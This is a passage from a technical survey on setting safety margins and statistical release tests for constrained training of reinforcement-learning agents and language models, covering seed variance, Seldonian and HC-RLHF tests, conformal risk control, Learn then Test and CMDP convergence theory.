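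Suppose the costs of 21, 24, 25, 26 and 29 were each averaged over 50 test episodes, and that cost varied between episodes with a standard deviation of 10. Test noise would then contribute 10²/50 = 2.0 to the observed variance of 8.5. Subtracting it leaves a variance of 6.5, or a standard deviation between runs of 2.55, and reduces the prediction margin from 6.8 to about 6.0. The new margin is approximate because the t distribution no longer applies exactly after the subtraction.

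If a few disastrous episodes raised the standard deviation between episodes to 30, test noise alone would contribute a variance of 18, more than twice the observed total of 8.5. Subtracting it would give a negative estimate of the variance between runs. The tests would be too noisy to show whether the runs differ, so this estimate would not justify a margin of zero. The team would need about 1,060 episodes per run to reduce the noise variance to a tenth of the observed total. Since testing usually takes far fewer resources than training, running more episodes is better than relying on a large subtraction.

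The formula fails if every model is run on the same episodes. An unusually hard set would raise all five costs together, shifting the mean without widening the spread. Subtracting the full v/N would then remove too much, and training more models would not reveal the error in the mean.

In *Audit-First VAPO*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle to language models. They point out that repeated seeds measure variability in training, while test questions within one seed measure variability in evaluation, so one cannot replace the other. Three models tested on 1,000 questions each give 3,000 answers but only three observations of the training process. Hu, Hu and colleagues therefore resample both seeds and questions to compute confidence intervals.

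### What five runs can't reveal

Five costs are far too few to test whether costs follow a bell curve. An extreme outlier can look unremarkable because it inflates the standard deviation. If four runs cost 24 and the fifth costs 500, the fifth is only 1.79 standard deviations above the mean, which is the maximum possible in any sample of five.

A worse problem is a type of failure that doesn't occur in any of the pilots. In the lane-keeping and drone experiments, some runs seem to have succeeded completely while others failed completely. If one run in ten fails like this, there is a 59% chance that none of five pilots will. The team would then see five similar costs and calculate a small margin that gives no protection against such a failure. With 19 pilots, the chance of seeing no failures is still 14%.

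The calculations also require the pilots and the next run to come from the same recipe, with the same code, training data, model size, length of training and rule for choosing a checkpoint. Pilots on a smaller model take less compute, but they don't meet this condition. Neither do the best five of ten attempts, or the five runs left after someone discarded those that looked broken. If the team would restart a broken run in production too, it can apply the same restart rule to the pilots, but it has to set that rule in advance.

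Pilot runs that differ only in their seed can understate the variation. If the real recipe will use newly collected data each time, the pilots should use different data samples too. Otherwise they show only how much results vary between runs on one dataset, and the next model may differ by more.

### Why the team needs pilots at the new limit

Tightening the limit changes the training recipe, so a run trained with a limit of 18.2 is not exchangeable with pilot runs trained at 25. Even the ranking method doesn't apply unless we assume that every cost shifts by the same amount.

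That assumption can fail in two ways. First, the mean cost may fall by less than the limit does. If it fell by only 0.7 for each unit of tightening, a margin of 6.8 would lower the mean by 4.8, which is enough only if the spread is known to be 2.92. Second, the spread may change. A limit close to the cost of the safest achievable policy could make training less stable and the results more scattered.

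The spread might instead shrink in proportion to the cost. In that case, the team should calculate the margins from the logarithms of the costs, which lowers the tolerance margin from 12.3 to 9.7 and the prediction margin from 6.8 to 5.9. The five pilots fit both assumptions about equally well, so the team can't tell from them which margins are right.

Hu and colleagues have some evidence that reliability changes as a limit gets tighter. They trained language models on maths problems using an automatic checker whose mistakes can push training in the wrong direction. Their method applied only the updates it classified as trustworthy. They varied the limit on the share of applied updates that were harmful, and repeated each setting 60 times with different seeds and data splits.

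| Permitted share of harmful updates | Measured share | Share of updates applied | Repetitions that met every requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.38% | 50.3% | 60 of 60 |
| 8% | 6.97% | 41.3% | 58 of 60 |
| 6% | 5.54% | 30.2% | 54 of 60 |

A team that had tested only the 10% setting would have seen no failures and might have expected none at 6%, where one repetition in ten failed. One likely reason is that, at the stricter setting, the measured share was closer to its ceiling and the share of updates applied was closer to a required minimum of 25%. These repetitions test the filter on updates rather than the safety of finished models, so the comparison is indirect.

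The remedy is to use the first pilots only to choose a provisional margin, then train new pilots at the new limit. In the invented example, suppose five new runs with a training limit of 18.2 have costs of 15, 17, 18, 20 and 22, with a mean of 18.4 and a standard deviation of 2.70. The prediction bound for the next run is 18.4 + 2.335 × 2.70 = 24.7, just within the deployment limit of 25. The tolerance bound is 29.8, so the stronger guarantee would still require a tighter training limit or more runs.

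This second calculation no longer depends on how costs respond to tightening, because the new pilots already reflect the response. It still assumes a bell curve. The team could estimate the spread more precisely by pooling both groups, but only if tightening left the spread unchanged. Five runs per group are too few to check this well, because a standard test at the 5% level would detect an increase only if the new standard deviation were at least 2.5 times the old one.

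If the new pilots fail the check, the team can tighten the limit again, but it should train fresh runs each time. It should also decide in advance how many attempts to allow, since each one is another chance to pass by luck.

### Choosing a setting by how many seeds comply

Some teams may prefer to skip the formulas and choose a setting at which every seed complies. Hu and colleagues report the counts needed for this from a separate experiment, in which they trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. They compared four thresholds for how trustworthy an update had to be, with three training seeds at each. Of all proposed updates, at most 5% could be harmful, and the method had to apply at least 25%.

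| Threshold | Harmful updates | Updates applied | Accuracy on maths | Seeds that met both requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.14% | 100% | 70.5% | 0 of 3 |
| q50 | 4.89% | 50.2% | 73.6% | 2 of 3 |
| q60 | 3.68% | 41.3% | 74.1% | 3 of 3 |
| q75 | 2.34% | 28.7% | 73.5% | 3 of 3 |
| q90 | 1.08% | 12.9% | 71.6% | 0 of 3 |

The q50 setting meets both requirements on average, but one of its three seeds does not. A team that looked only at the means could choose q50 because it applies the most updates. Counting the seeds that meet both requirements favours q60, whose mean is 1.3 points below the ceiling, and the stricter setting does not reduce accuracy here. At q90 the method is so conservative that it misses the required minimum on every seed, so a tighter setting isn't always safer when there is also a minimum to meet.

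Three seeds are still very weak evidence. A recipe that complied only 37% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing on all three, and the difference between two passes and three could easily be luck. The count also leaves out how far each seed was from the limit. Against a limit of 25, three costs of 24.9 and three costs of 15 would both count as three passes, though the second recipe would probably be much more reliable. A team with only a few seeds should calculate a bound from the individual costs, and use the count to quickly reject settings that have already failed.

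## Can a test on held-out data set or replace the margin?

A test on held-out data can replace the margin as the source of a safety guarantee. It measures the finished model, so the team no longer has to predict how safe the model will be after training. But a test can only reject unsafe models, and it will reject many if the team trains right at the deployment limit. A margin still helps a model pass the test, and the team can choose its size for that purpose.

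### Why cost looks too low in training

An optimiser selects for low measured cost, which is true cost plus random error. Suppose 20 candidate models all have a true cost of 25, and a team measures each with a standard error of 2. The lowest measurement will average about 21.3, so if the team picks that model, it will think the model is well within a limit of 25 when it is exactly at the limit. Training makes far more comparisons, often on the same examples, and a flexible model can also partly memorise those examples.

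Reinforcement learning in a simulator avoids some of this problem because each update uses new episodes, though choosing the best of several checkpoints brings it back. Language-model training, by contrast, usually uses a fixed set of prompts.

*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) measured how badly constraints can fail on new data. The classifiers had to meet several requirements at once, such as keeping each ethnic group's false positive rate no higher than the overall rate. The usual method trains the model and adjusts the multipliers on the same data. The paper's alternative trains the model on half the data and adjusts the multipliers on the other half. The table gives results for the version closest to the ordinary multiplier scheme, averaged over 100 random splits. A positive violation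 is the amount by which the model broke its worst constraint on test data.

| Prediction task | Violation, same data | Violation, separate halves | Error rate, same data | Error rate, separate halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-crime communities | 0.001 | −0.012 | 18.1% | 19.5% |
| Matching business listings | 0.042 | 0.041 | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| Income above $50,000 | 0.013 | 0.008 | 15.6% | 16.5% |
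| Reoffending | 0.029 | 0.006 | 34.9% | 37.8% |

During training, no average violation exceeded 0.003. Using separate data reduced the violation on three of the four tasks but removed it only on the crime task. It also raised the error rate on all four, probably in part because the model had half as much data to learn from. These figures are averages over 100 splits, so some individual models may have broken a constraint even on the crime task.

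Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023), in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, calculated the margin that this kind of error requires. They proved that if a binding constraint holds exactly on n training examples, the probability that it holds in general approaches one half as n grows. Runs that scatter around their limit have the same odds, but here the randomness comes from the sample of data instead of the seed. To raise the probability to 1 − α, training has to enforce a limit that is lower by

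z × σ/√n

where σ is the standard deviation of cost between examples and z is the 1 − α quantile of the normal distribution. With σ = 5, n = 10,000 and α = 5%, the margin is only 0.08.

Xue and colleagues tested a close approximation of this rule on income data, with 100 repetitions. The fairness constraint held about half the time without a margin and about as often as intended with one. Setting the margin for a 95% chance of compliance raised the error rate by about 2%. The proof assumes a smooth problem with one best solution, and training a large neural network is not such a problem. The probability also applies to each constraint separately, so two independent constraints that each hold 95% of the time will both hold only about 90% of the time.

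More data shrinks this margin towards zero but doesn't reduce differences between seeds. A test of the finished model accounts for both, because it measures the model's cost regardless of what caused it.

### Train, test, then release or refuse

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, built a general framework around such a test. They called it Seldonian, after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Write a for the training algorithm, D for its data and g for the amount by which a model's expected cost exceeds the limit. The algorithm must satisfy

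P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

This is the earlier requirement on whole training runs, P(J > d) ≤ δ, except that the data are random as well as the seed. The usual way to meet it has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts. Thomas and colleagues used 20% for training and 80% for the test.
2. Train one candidate model on the first part.
3. Use the second part to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's cost, which the true cost exceeds with probability at most δ.
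4. Release the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The guarantee holds whichever candidate step 2 produces. A poor optimiser or an unlucky seed makes a rejection more likely, but it cannot bias the test because the candidate is fixed before the test data are used. Without the split, training could select a model that happens to look safe on the test data, and the risk of accepting an unsafe one could grow with the number of candidates, as in sample-average approximation.

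The method also has a margin in step 2. The simplest version of the test uses Hoeffding's inequality and adds b × √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the measured mean cost, where b is the range of possible costs and n is the number of test items. When the algorithm chooses a candidate, it predicts this bound but makes the added term about 41% larger, because the candidate's measured cost at that stage is likely to be too low. Without the increase, a candidate that only just passed the predicted test would often fail the real one.

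One experiment tested a Seldonian algorithm in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where a policy sets the insulin dose before each meal. A new policy must not make dangerously low blood sugar more common than it is under the current one. In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never returned a policy that broke this requirement. A standard algorithm often returned one, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm could find safe improvements with three to six months of data, and until then the patient would stay on the existing treatment.

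This fallback is essential. An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" satisfies the requirement, so the framework suits a company that can keep using its old model while it works on a new one.

The guarantee also limits unsafe releases as a share of all attempts, including those that release nothing. Suppose 90 of 100 candidates are barely over the limit and pass 10% of the time, while the other 10 are clearly safe and always pass. The test then releases 9 unsafe models and 10 safe ones. An unsafe model is released in 9% of attempts, which satisfies the requirement at δ = 10%, but nearly half of the released models are unsafe. A recipe that usually produces safe candidates therefore matters even with a valid test.

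### HC-RLHF: a pessimistic limit and a test

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, brought the framework to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, keeps the separate reward and cost models of Safe RLHF and its multiplier. It adds a test on held-out prompts and trains under a stricter constraint:

mean cost + K × s ≤ τ

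Here s is the standard deviation of cost between responses and τ is the deployment limit, so the margin is K × s. The multiplier K depends on the permitted failure probability δ, the batch size B and the number of test items n:

K = 4 × t_B/√B + 2 × t_n/√n

t_B and t_n are the 1 − δ quantiles of Student's t distribution with B − 1 and n − 1 degrees of freedom, respectively. Without the coefficients 4 and 2, the first term would be the usual allowance for noise in one training batch, and the second would be the allowance used in the test itself. The coefficients inflate both terms because training compares so many versions of the model. No theory determines their values. Chittepu and colleagues chose them because they balanced safety and helpfulness well.

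With δ = 0.1, a batch of 64 and 4,000 test items:

- The batch term is 4 × 1.295/8 = 0.648.
- The test term is 2 × 1.282/63.2 = 0.041.
- K is their sum, about 0.69 standard deviations.

The test requires a margin of only 1.282/63.2, or about 0.02, standard deviations. Training enforces a margin 34 times as large. If s is 5 and τ is 0, the training target is a mean cost of −3.4, but a model passes the test if its mean cost on the test items is −0.10 or lower.

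The batch size of 64 assumes that B counts prompts, but the paper doesn't specify whether it counts prompts or responses. Each of four graphics processors handled 16 prompts at a time with two responses per prompt, for a total of 64 prompts or 128 responses. If B is 128, K falls to about 0.50. The algorithm also estimates the mean and standard deviation from up to 1,024 recent responses, and using 1,024 as B would give a K of 0.20. The size of the margin therefore depends mostly on how one counts a batch. The formula doesn't account for how much finished models differ between seeds.

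The test is a one-sided t-test. The trained model answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the upper bound is the mean score plus t_n × s/√n. If the bound is at or below τ, the algorithm releases the model.

This bound is exact only if the sample mean follows a bell curve. That is a reasonable approximation with 4,000 answers, unless a few extreme costs dominate the total. Thomas and colleagues call such methods "quasi-Seldonian" because their guarantee is approximate. Chittepu and colleagues also give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume a bell curve but requires a known range of costs. If that range were 40 wide, this version would add 0.68 to the measured mean, compared with 0.10 for the t-test in the example.

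Both versions assume that deployment prompts resemble the test prompts, and both treat the cost model's scores as correct. They also apply only to the mean cost. A model trained to a mean cost exactly 0.69 standard deviations below the limit would still give answers above the limit about a quarter of the time if costs were normally distributed.

### What the HC-RLHF experiments support

Chittepu and colleagues ran the whole procedure 30 times with a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, at τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. Each trial used 1,000 training items resampled from the same data, and none returned an unsafe model. With no failures in 30 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, just below the permitted 10%. However, the resampled training sets overlap, so the trials vary less than they would with 30 fresh datasets.

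All 30 candidates also passed the test. This is evidence that the recipe produces safe candidates at this limit, perhaps because of the margin, but it provides no evidence about whether the test catches unsafe ones. Safe RLHF did not go through the same 30 trials, so it is also unclear whether the margin was necessary.

A second experiment compared the two methods at five deployment limits, with one trial per limit. It used Llama-3.2-3B, 72,000 training items and 4,000 test items.

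| Deployment limit τ | Safe RLHF | HC-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | Safe |
| −4 | Safe | Safe |
| −7 | Safe | Safe |
| −9 | Unsafe | Safe |
| −12 | Unsafe | Safe |

We would expect this pattern if only the two strictest limits were binding. Safe RLHF aims at the limit itself, so it should miss a binding limit about half the time, while HC-RLHF aims below the limit. But two misses in two trials could easily happen by luck. Even if the five limits counted as five independent trials of HC-RLHF, no failures in five would only put its failure rate below 45%. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that one trial can't establish Safe RLHF's failure rate.

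The stricter constraint did not make the model less helpful in a comparison on 100 new prompts. With Llama-3.2-3B as the base, a GPT-4 model judged HC-RLHF's answer more helpful 55% of the time and Safe RLHF's 30% of the time. This is surprising for a tighter limit, but the margin may not be the cause, because HC-RLHF also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the original Safe RLHF.

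### How much margin does the test need?

The two effects are easier to separate in an invented example than in these experiments. Suppose the deployment limit is 0, the standard deviation of cost between answers is 5, and the test uses 4,000 answers with δ = 0.1. Suppose also that the true mean costs of finished models are normally distributed around the training limit, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

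| Margin | Runs over the limit | Runs that pass the test | Runs over the limit that pass anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 42% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 78% | 0.2% |
| 1.0 | 2.3% | 96% | 0.04% |

With no margin, the test cuts the share of runs that end in an unsafe release from 50% to 0.3%. A margin of 1 without a test cuts it to 2.3%, and the team would need to know the spread between runs to choose that margin. The 0.3% is far below δ because only a model exactly at the limit has a 10% chance of passing, while one with a true mean of 0.1 passes about 0.5% of the time.

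The margin mainly affects the pass rate. Without it, the team needs 2.4 runs on average to get one that passes, while with a margin of 1 it usually needs only one. HC-RLHF's formula would give a margin of 3.4 here, which is much more than the team needs to pass this test. A better rule would set the margin to the test's own allowance (0.10 here) plus an allowance for the spread between runs. If the team underestimates that spread, it will have to train more models, but the guarantee still holds.

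### Retraining until one seed passes

If a model fails the test, the obvious response is to retrain with a different seed and test again. As in the search for a backoff, each new attempt raises the chance that some model passes by luck. If five models are exactly at the limit and each has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 41%, even if each is tested on new data.

The standard fix is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of k planned attempts at level δ/k. This makes the test only slightly stricter here. For five attempts at δ/5 = 2%, the required gap below the limit grows from 0.020 to 0.032 standard deviations, so the measured mean in the example must be at most −0.16 instead of −0.10. A team that doesn't want to set the number of attempts in advance can use δ/2 for the first, δ/4 for the second, δ/8 for the third and so on, since these never add up to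 more than δ.

The team can reuse the same test data if it learns only whether each model passed or failed, because it could then have listed all the seeds in advance, and the correction covers every seed on the list. If the team looks at which prompts went wrong and adjusts the training to fix them, the test set has become training data and the team needs a new test set.

A team can also test many checkpoints at once. Wang, Zhang and Liu (2026) did this for language-model agents in *When Should an Agent Refresh?*, with a limit on computation instead of harm. They trained a small controller with a multiplier, then used held-out tasks to compute simultaneously valid bounds on computation and success for every saved checkpoint. They would deploy the checkpoint with the best success bound among those that met the computation limit, or a fixed schedule if none did. On a standard set of coding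 tasks, the chosen controller used 0.524 of the full amount of computation, which was above the budget of 0.50 but within the allowed tolerance of 0.53.

### Conformal risk control

The tests described so far accept or reject a finished model. A team can also use held-out data to adjust a model until it meets the safety limit. For example, the team might score a chatbot's answers with a harm classifier, replace every answer that scores above a threshold with a refusal, and look for the most permissive threshold that still meets the limit.

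Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for this. Let R be the average loss on n calibration items at a given threshold, B the largest possible loss (no longer the batch size) and α the target. The rule picks the most permissive threshold at which

(n/(n + 1)) × R + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

For a 5% target, 1,000 calibration items and losses of at most 1, R must be at most (0.05 × 1,001 − 1)/1,000, or 4.905%, so the margin is only 0.095 percentage points. If each item is either harmful or harmless, at most 49 of the 1,000 may be harmful.

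The left-hand side is the average loss over n + 1 items if the next item's loss is as large as possible. If that average is within the target, so is the average with the next item's real loss. If the items are exchangeable, the next one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is also within the target. With only 19 calibration items, the formula requires zero loss on all of them, by the same calculation that required 19 pilot runs for a 95% guarantee on the next run.

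As with Vovk's spam filter, the guarantee holds only on average. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to finding tumours in medical images, with a 10% target for the share of tumour pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results follow a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%. Some of that spread comes from measuring each result on only 781 images, but a hospital that calibrates once could still easily end up above the target.

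The rule also requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss on any item. The chatbot filter meets this condition if a refusal always counts as harmless. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the condition fails, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. Their simplest fix replaces the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with a less cautious fix, which smooths only the average loss curve and has a guarantee that holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) finds that the proof actually depends on stability, which roughly means that adding one more example should hardly change the chosen threshold.

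This condition makes conformal risk control a poor way to choose the training margin itself. Each training limit requires training a separate model, and because results vary with the random seed, a model trained to a stricter limit may be less safe than one trained to a looser limit.

### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) drops that condition and gives a stronger guarantee. The team lists N settings before seeing the calibration data. For each setting, it then tests the hypothesis that the true risk is above the target α and calculates a p-value, which is roughly the chance of seeing results this good if the hypothesis were true. It keeps the settings whose p-values are low enough after a correction for multiple tests, which means at most δ/N with the Bonferroni correction.

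With probability at least 1 − δ, every remaining setting is within the target. The team can then choose the most useful of these, even using the same calibration data. If none remains, the team must abstain, as in the Seldonian framework. The calibration items must be independent draws from the same source, a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability.

For a 5% target, 1,000 calibration items that are each harmful or harmless, and δ = 10%, exact binomial calculations give these limits:

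| Method | Harmful items allowed in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 49 |
| Learn then Test, one setting | 40 |
| Learn then Test, ten settings with Bonferroni | 34 |

The gap between 49 and 40 comes from requiring the guarantee to hold for 90% of calibration sets instead of on average. A company that calibrates and releases a single model has good reason to accept that gap.

*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids the further drop to 34. The team orders the settings in advance, usually from strictest to loosest, tests each at the full level δ, and stops at the first one that fails. The procedure can accept an unsafe setting only if it accepts the first unsafe one in the order, which has a probability of at most δ. Retraining until a seed passes does need a correction, because it continues after failures and stops at the first pass.

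A team could use this procedure to choose a training margin by training one model at each of several limits, testing them from the largest margin to the smallest, and releasing the last one that passes before the first failure. This takes a lot of compute, and a failure at a strict limit caused by an unlucky seed would end the testing early. But the procedure requires no assumption about how cost changes with the limit.

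The correction is substantial when the number of settings is large. *IntroConformal* (2026) filters false claims out of the answers of models that interpret images, using 400 calibration prompts and up to 20,000 candidate thresholds. Testing each threshold separately for a risk of at most 10% guarantees only a risk of at most 17.0% for all of them together, because Hoeffding's inequality adds 5.4 percentage points to the measured risk for one threshold at δ = 0.1 but 12.4 points for 20,000 at once.

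### Uses in language models

Most recent applications calibrate a filter or decision rule around a finished language model without changing its training. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025), for example, treats the language models as black boxes and uses conformal risk control to balance a safety measure against another objective.

*CORA* (2026) applies the same method to agents that operate a phone. The agent carries out an action automatically only if the action's risk score is below a threshold, and the user sets a budget for harm, such as 1%. The paper describes this budget as meaning that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. Its formula gives a weaker guarantee because it divides by all the actions the agent proposes, including those it doesn't carry out. If the agent carries out only a fifth of the actions it proposes, up to 5% of those it carries out could be harmful within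 a 1% budget.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) limits the risk among the answers the system actually gives, which is closer to what a user experiences. It tests thresholds from strictest to loosest and stops at the first failure, so it needs no correction for multiple tests. But a strict threshold lets few answers through, which leaves less data for estimating their risk.

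The number of settings to adjust can also determine which method is used. Limiting invented statements takes a single threshold, so *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, uses conformal risk control for it. Limiting omissions involves two settings, so for those it uses Learn then Test with a fixed sequence. *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* (Estievenart, Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025) describes a system outside language models that also needs two thresholds, one for normal images and another for faults. The system passes everything in between to an expert, and if no pair of thresholds passes the test, the expert gets every image.

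*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares the two kinds of guarantee for monitors of a model's output. It suggests the high-probability guarantee when a single violation would be serious and there is enough calibration data, since that guarantee needs more data and sets a more cautious threshold.

Calibration can't make the underlying model safer. If the model gives harmful answers to many ordinary questions and the classifier can't tell those answers from good ones, the only threshold that meets the target may be one at which the system refuses almost everything. The team would then have to train a safer model and calibrate again, because the old threshold's guarantee doesn't cover the new model.

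## What does a tighter training limit guarantee, and what does it cost?

In small problems, researchers can prove that a suitable margin eliminates violations. But many of these proofs cover only an average over training or over runs, so individual models can still break the limit. A margin of m lowers reward by at most m/slack times the difference in reward between the best policy at the limit and the safest policy, where slack is how far the safest policy stays below the limit.

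### Safe episodes can pay for unsafe ones

Theorems about safe reinforcement learning often follow an algorithm through T episodes of training, with a policy π_t in episode t. A common measure of safety is the total violation:

max(0, sum of (J_C(π_t) − d))

In this sum, a safe episode cancels an unsafe one, which researchers call *error cancellation*. *Strong violation* counts only the episodes above the limit:

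sum of max(0, J_C(π_t) − d)

Suppose the limit is 25 and training lasts four episodes:

| Episode | Expected cost | Cost minus limit | Strong violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | +10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | −10 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | +5 | 5 |
| 4 | 18 | −7 | 0 |
| Total | | −2 | 15 |

The ordinary measure gives a violation of 0 even though two of the four policies were unsafe, while the strong measure gives 15. Cumulative violation in the CRAX benchmark is a rescaled version of the strong measure.

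Error cancellation can make a tiny margin look very effective. Suppose a theorem guarantees that the total violation over 10,000 episodes is at most 500. A margin of 0.05 adds up to 500 over those episodes, so it reduces the guaranteed violation to zero. But if the policies alternate between costs of 35 and 15, the margin only changes these to 34.95 and 14.95, and half the episodes are still almost 10 over the limit. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, point out that earlier proofs with margins rely on this kind of offset. (A CMDP, or constrained Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of safe reinforcement learning.)

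### How a fixed margin removes the violation

*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so finding the best policy under a cost limit becomes a linear program, a well-understood kind of problem. The algorithm doesn't know how the environment works, so it learns from T simulated steps, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

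They therefore train the policy to a limit of d − m, where m is about the size of that error. The policy can then exceed this tighter limit by up to m and still meet d. Without a margin, the theorem allows the policy to exceed d by up to ε. Adding the margin removes this excess and still keeps the reward within ε of the best possible.

The number of steps this takes grows as 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples it. Halving the slack also quadruples it. With the best earlier algorithm with no violation, the number of steps grew as 1/ε⁵, so halving ε multiplied it by 32.

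*Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction* (2022) uses the same reasoning. The errors in reward and cost shrink at the same rate, so a margin large enough to cover the constraint violation lowers the reward by an amount of at most the same order as the existing reward error.

The guarantee of Bai and colleagues covers only the expected cost over the algorithm's random choices, so individual runs can still end above d. The researchers tested the method on a simulated queue with room for five customers, where the policy controls the speed of service and the rate of arrivals. Over 200 simulations, the margin kept the constraint values within their limits, and the reward was similar to that without a margin. But they report only the mean and spread, not how many of the 200 policies complied.

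### A guarantee for the final policy

Many theorems also describe an average of all the policies from one run, not the last one. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) proves results about the last policy itself, for two algorithms that damp the swings in cost that the multiplier causes.

- RPG-PD uses *regularisation*, which means adding terms to the objective that make training more stable. One term rewards the policy for keeping some randomness, and the other discourages a large multiplier. The last policy comes within ε of the best reward and of the limit after roughly 1/ε⁶ iterations, so halving ε takes at least 64 times as many.
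- OPG-PD takes a trial step using the previous gradient, then uses the gradient at the trial point for the real step. It needs only about log²(1/ε) iterations, but the constant depends on the problem, and the proof requires all optimal policies to visit the states equally often.

With a training limit slightly tighter than the deployment limit, the last policy of either RPG-PD or OPG-PD does not violate the deployment limit. In a small experiment without this margin, both algorithms met the constraint at the end of training, while the last policy of a standard multiplier method violated it. RPG-PD earned slightly less reward than OPG-PD because of its regularisation.

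The main proofs assume exact gradients, so the algorithms involve no random sampling and their results don't vary with the seed. In ordinary training, a margin would also have to cover variation between seeds.

### FlexDOME: a margin that shrinks during training

FlexDOME, the algorithm of Zuo and colleagues, starts with a large margin and reduces it as the agent learns. The agent has to discover how its environment works while it acts, so its errors are largest at the beginning. The proof divides them into four parts and finds how fast each one shrinks with the episode number t:

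| Source of error | Shrinks as | Size after a million episodes, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy and multiplier | t^(−1/2) | 0.1% |
| Optimisation steps | t^(−1/3) | 1% |
| Estimates from limited data | t^(−1/6) | 10% |
| Regularisation | t^(−1/6) | 10% |

The margin also shrinks as t^(−1/6), apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor, and its constant is large enough that the margin eventually exceeds the sum of the four errors. After that point, no episode adds to the strong violation. If the margin shrank as t^(−1/4) instead, it would eventually fall below the bound on the estimation error, and the proof would no longer rule out new violations.

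FlexDOME needs regularisation because without it the cost can keep swinging by more than the shrinking margin can cover. In an experiment without regularisation, severe oscillations returned. But regularisation moves the policy that training aims for, possibly to the unsafe side of the limit, so the margin has to cover that error too.

Zuo and colleagues compare the resulting guarantees with those of earlier algorithms. The reward loss in the table is also a strong measure, so episodes with unusually high reward can't cancel shortfalls in others.

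| Algorithm | Strong violation | Strong reward loss | Guarantee for the last policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptAug-CMDP, CPD-PO and OMDPD | √T | √T | No |
| RPD-OE | T^0.93 | T^0.93 | Yes |
| UOpt-RPGPD | T^(6/7) | T^(6/7) | Yes |
| FlexDOME | Nearly constant | T^(5/6) | Yes |

"Nearly constant" means that the violation grows no faster than a power of log T. To achieve this, FlexDOME gives up reward in each episode in proportion to that episode's margin. The margin shrinks as t^(−1/6), and summing t^(−1/6) over T episodes gives about 1.2 × T^(5/6). For a million episodes, T^(5/6) is 100,000, while √T is 1,000. The average loss per episode falls over time, but halving it takes 64 times as many episodes.

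These rates also omit enormous constants. The main experiments use 20 states, five actions and five steps per episode. Each episode gets a safety score between 0 and 5, which must stay above a minimum. By the paper's formula, the margin after 80,000 episodes would be at least 4,800, about a thousand times the range of the score. The margin would take more than 10²⁷ episodes to fall to half the slack, where the proof becomes useful. Until then, the proof does not rule out the largest possible violation in every episode.

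The researchers therefore multiplied the margin by 0.00001, which brings it down to about 0.05 by the end of training. Across five seeds with this margin, FlexDOME's violations stayed near zero while those of the other algorithms kept accumulating. When the minimum score was fixed, FlexDOME lost slightly more reward than UOpt-RPGPD. This is encouraging evidence for a shrinking margin, but the margin that worked did not come from the theorem.

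A developer who already has a safe policy can get an even stronger guarantee. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the algorithm is given one policy strictly below the limit, along with that policy's costs. The algorithm tests safety with a pessimistic estimate of cost, which works like a margin that shrinks as data accumulate. With high probability, every policy it runs during training is safe, and the final policy's shortfall in reward shrinks as 1/√T. If the algorithm is given neither a safe policy nor its costs, the total violation is at most a constant.

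FlexDOME's bounds also hold with high probability, so both guarantees limit the share of training runs that can fail.

### Simmer: loosening the limit on a schedule

Simmer uses a similar idea with neural networks, but it has no proof of safety. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, noticed that training under a stricter limit usually produced a smaller burst of unsafe behaviour. On the Safety Gym tasks, they therefore started with a limit of 10 and raised it to 25 in steps of 5, so the margin falls from 15 to 0 during training.

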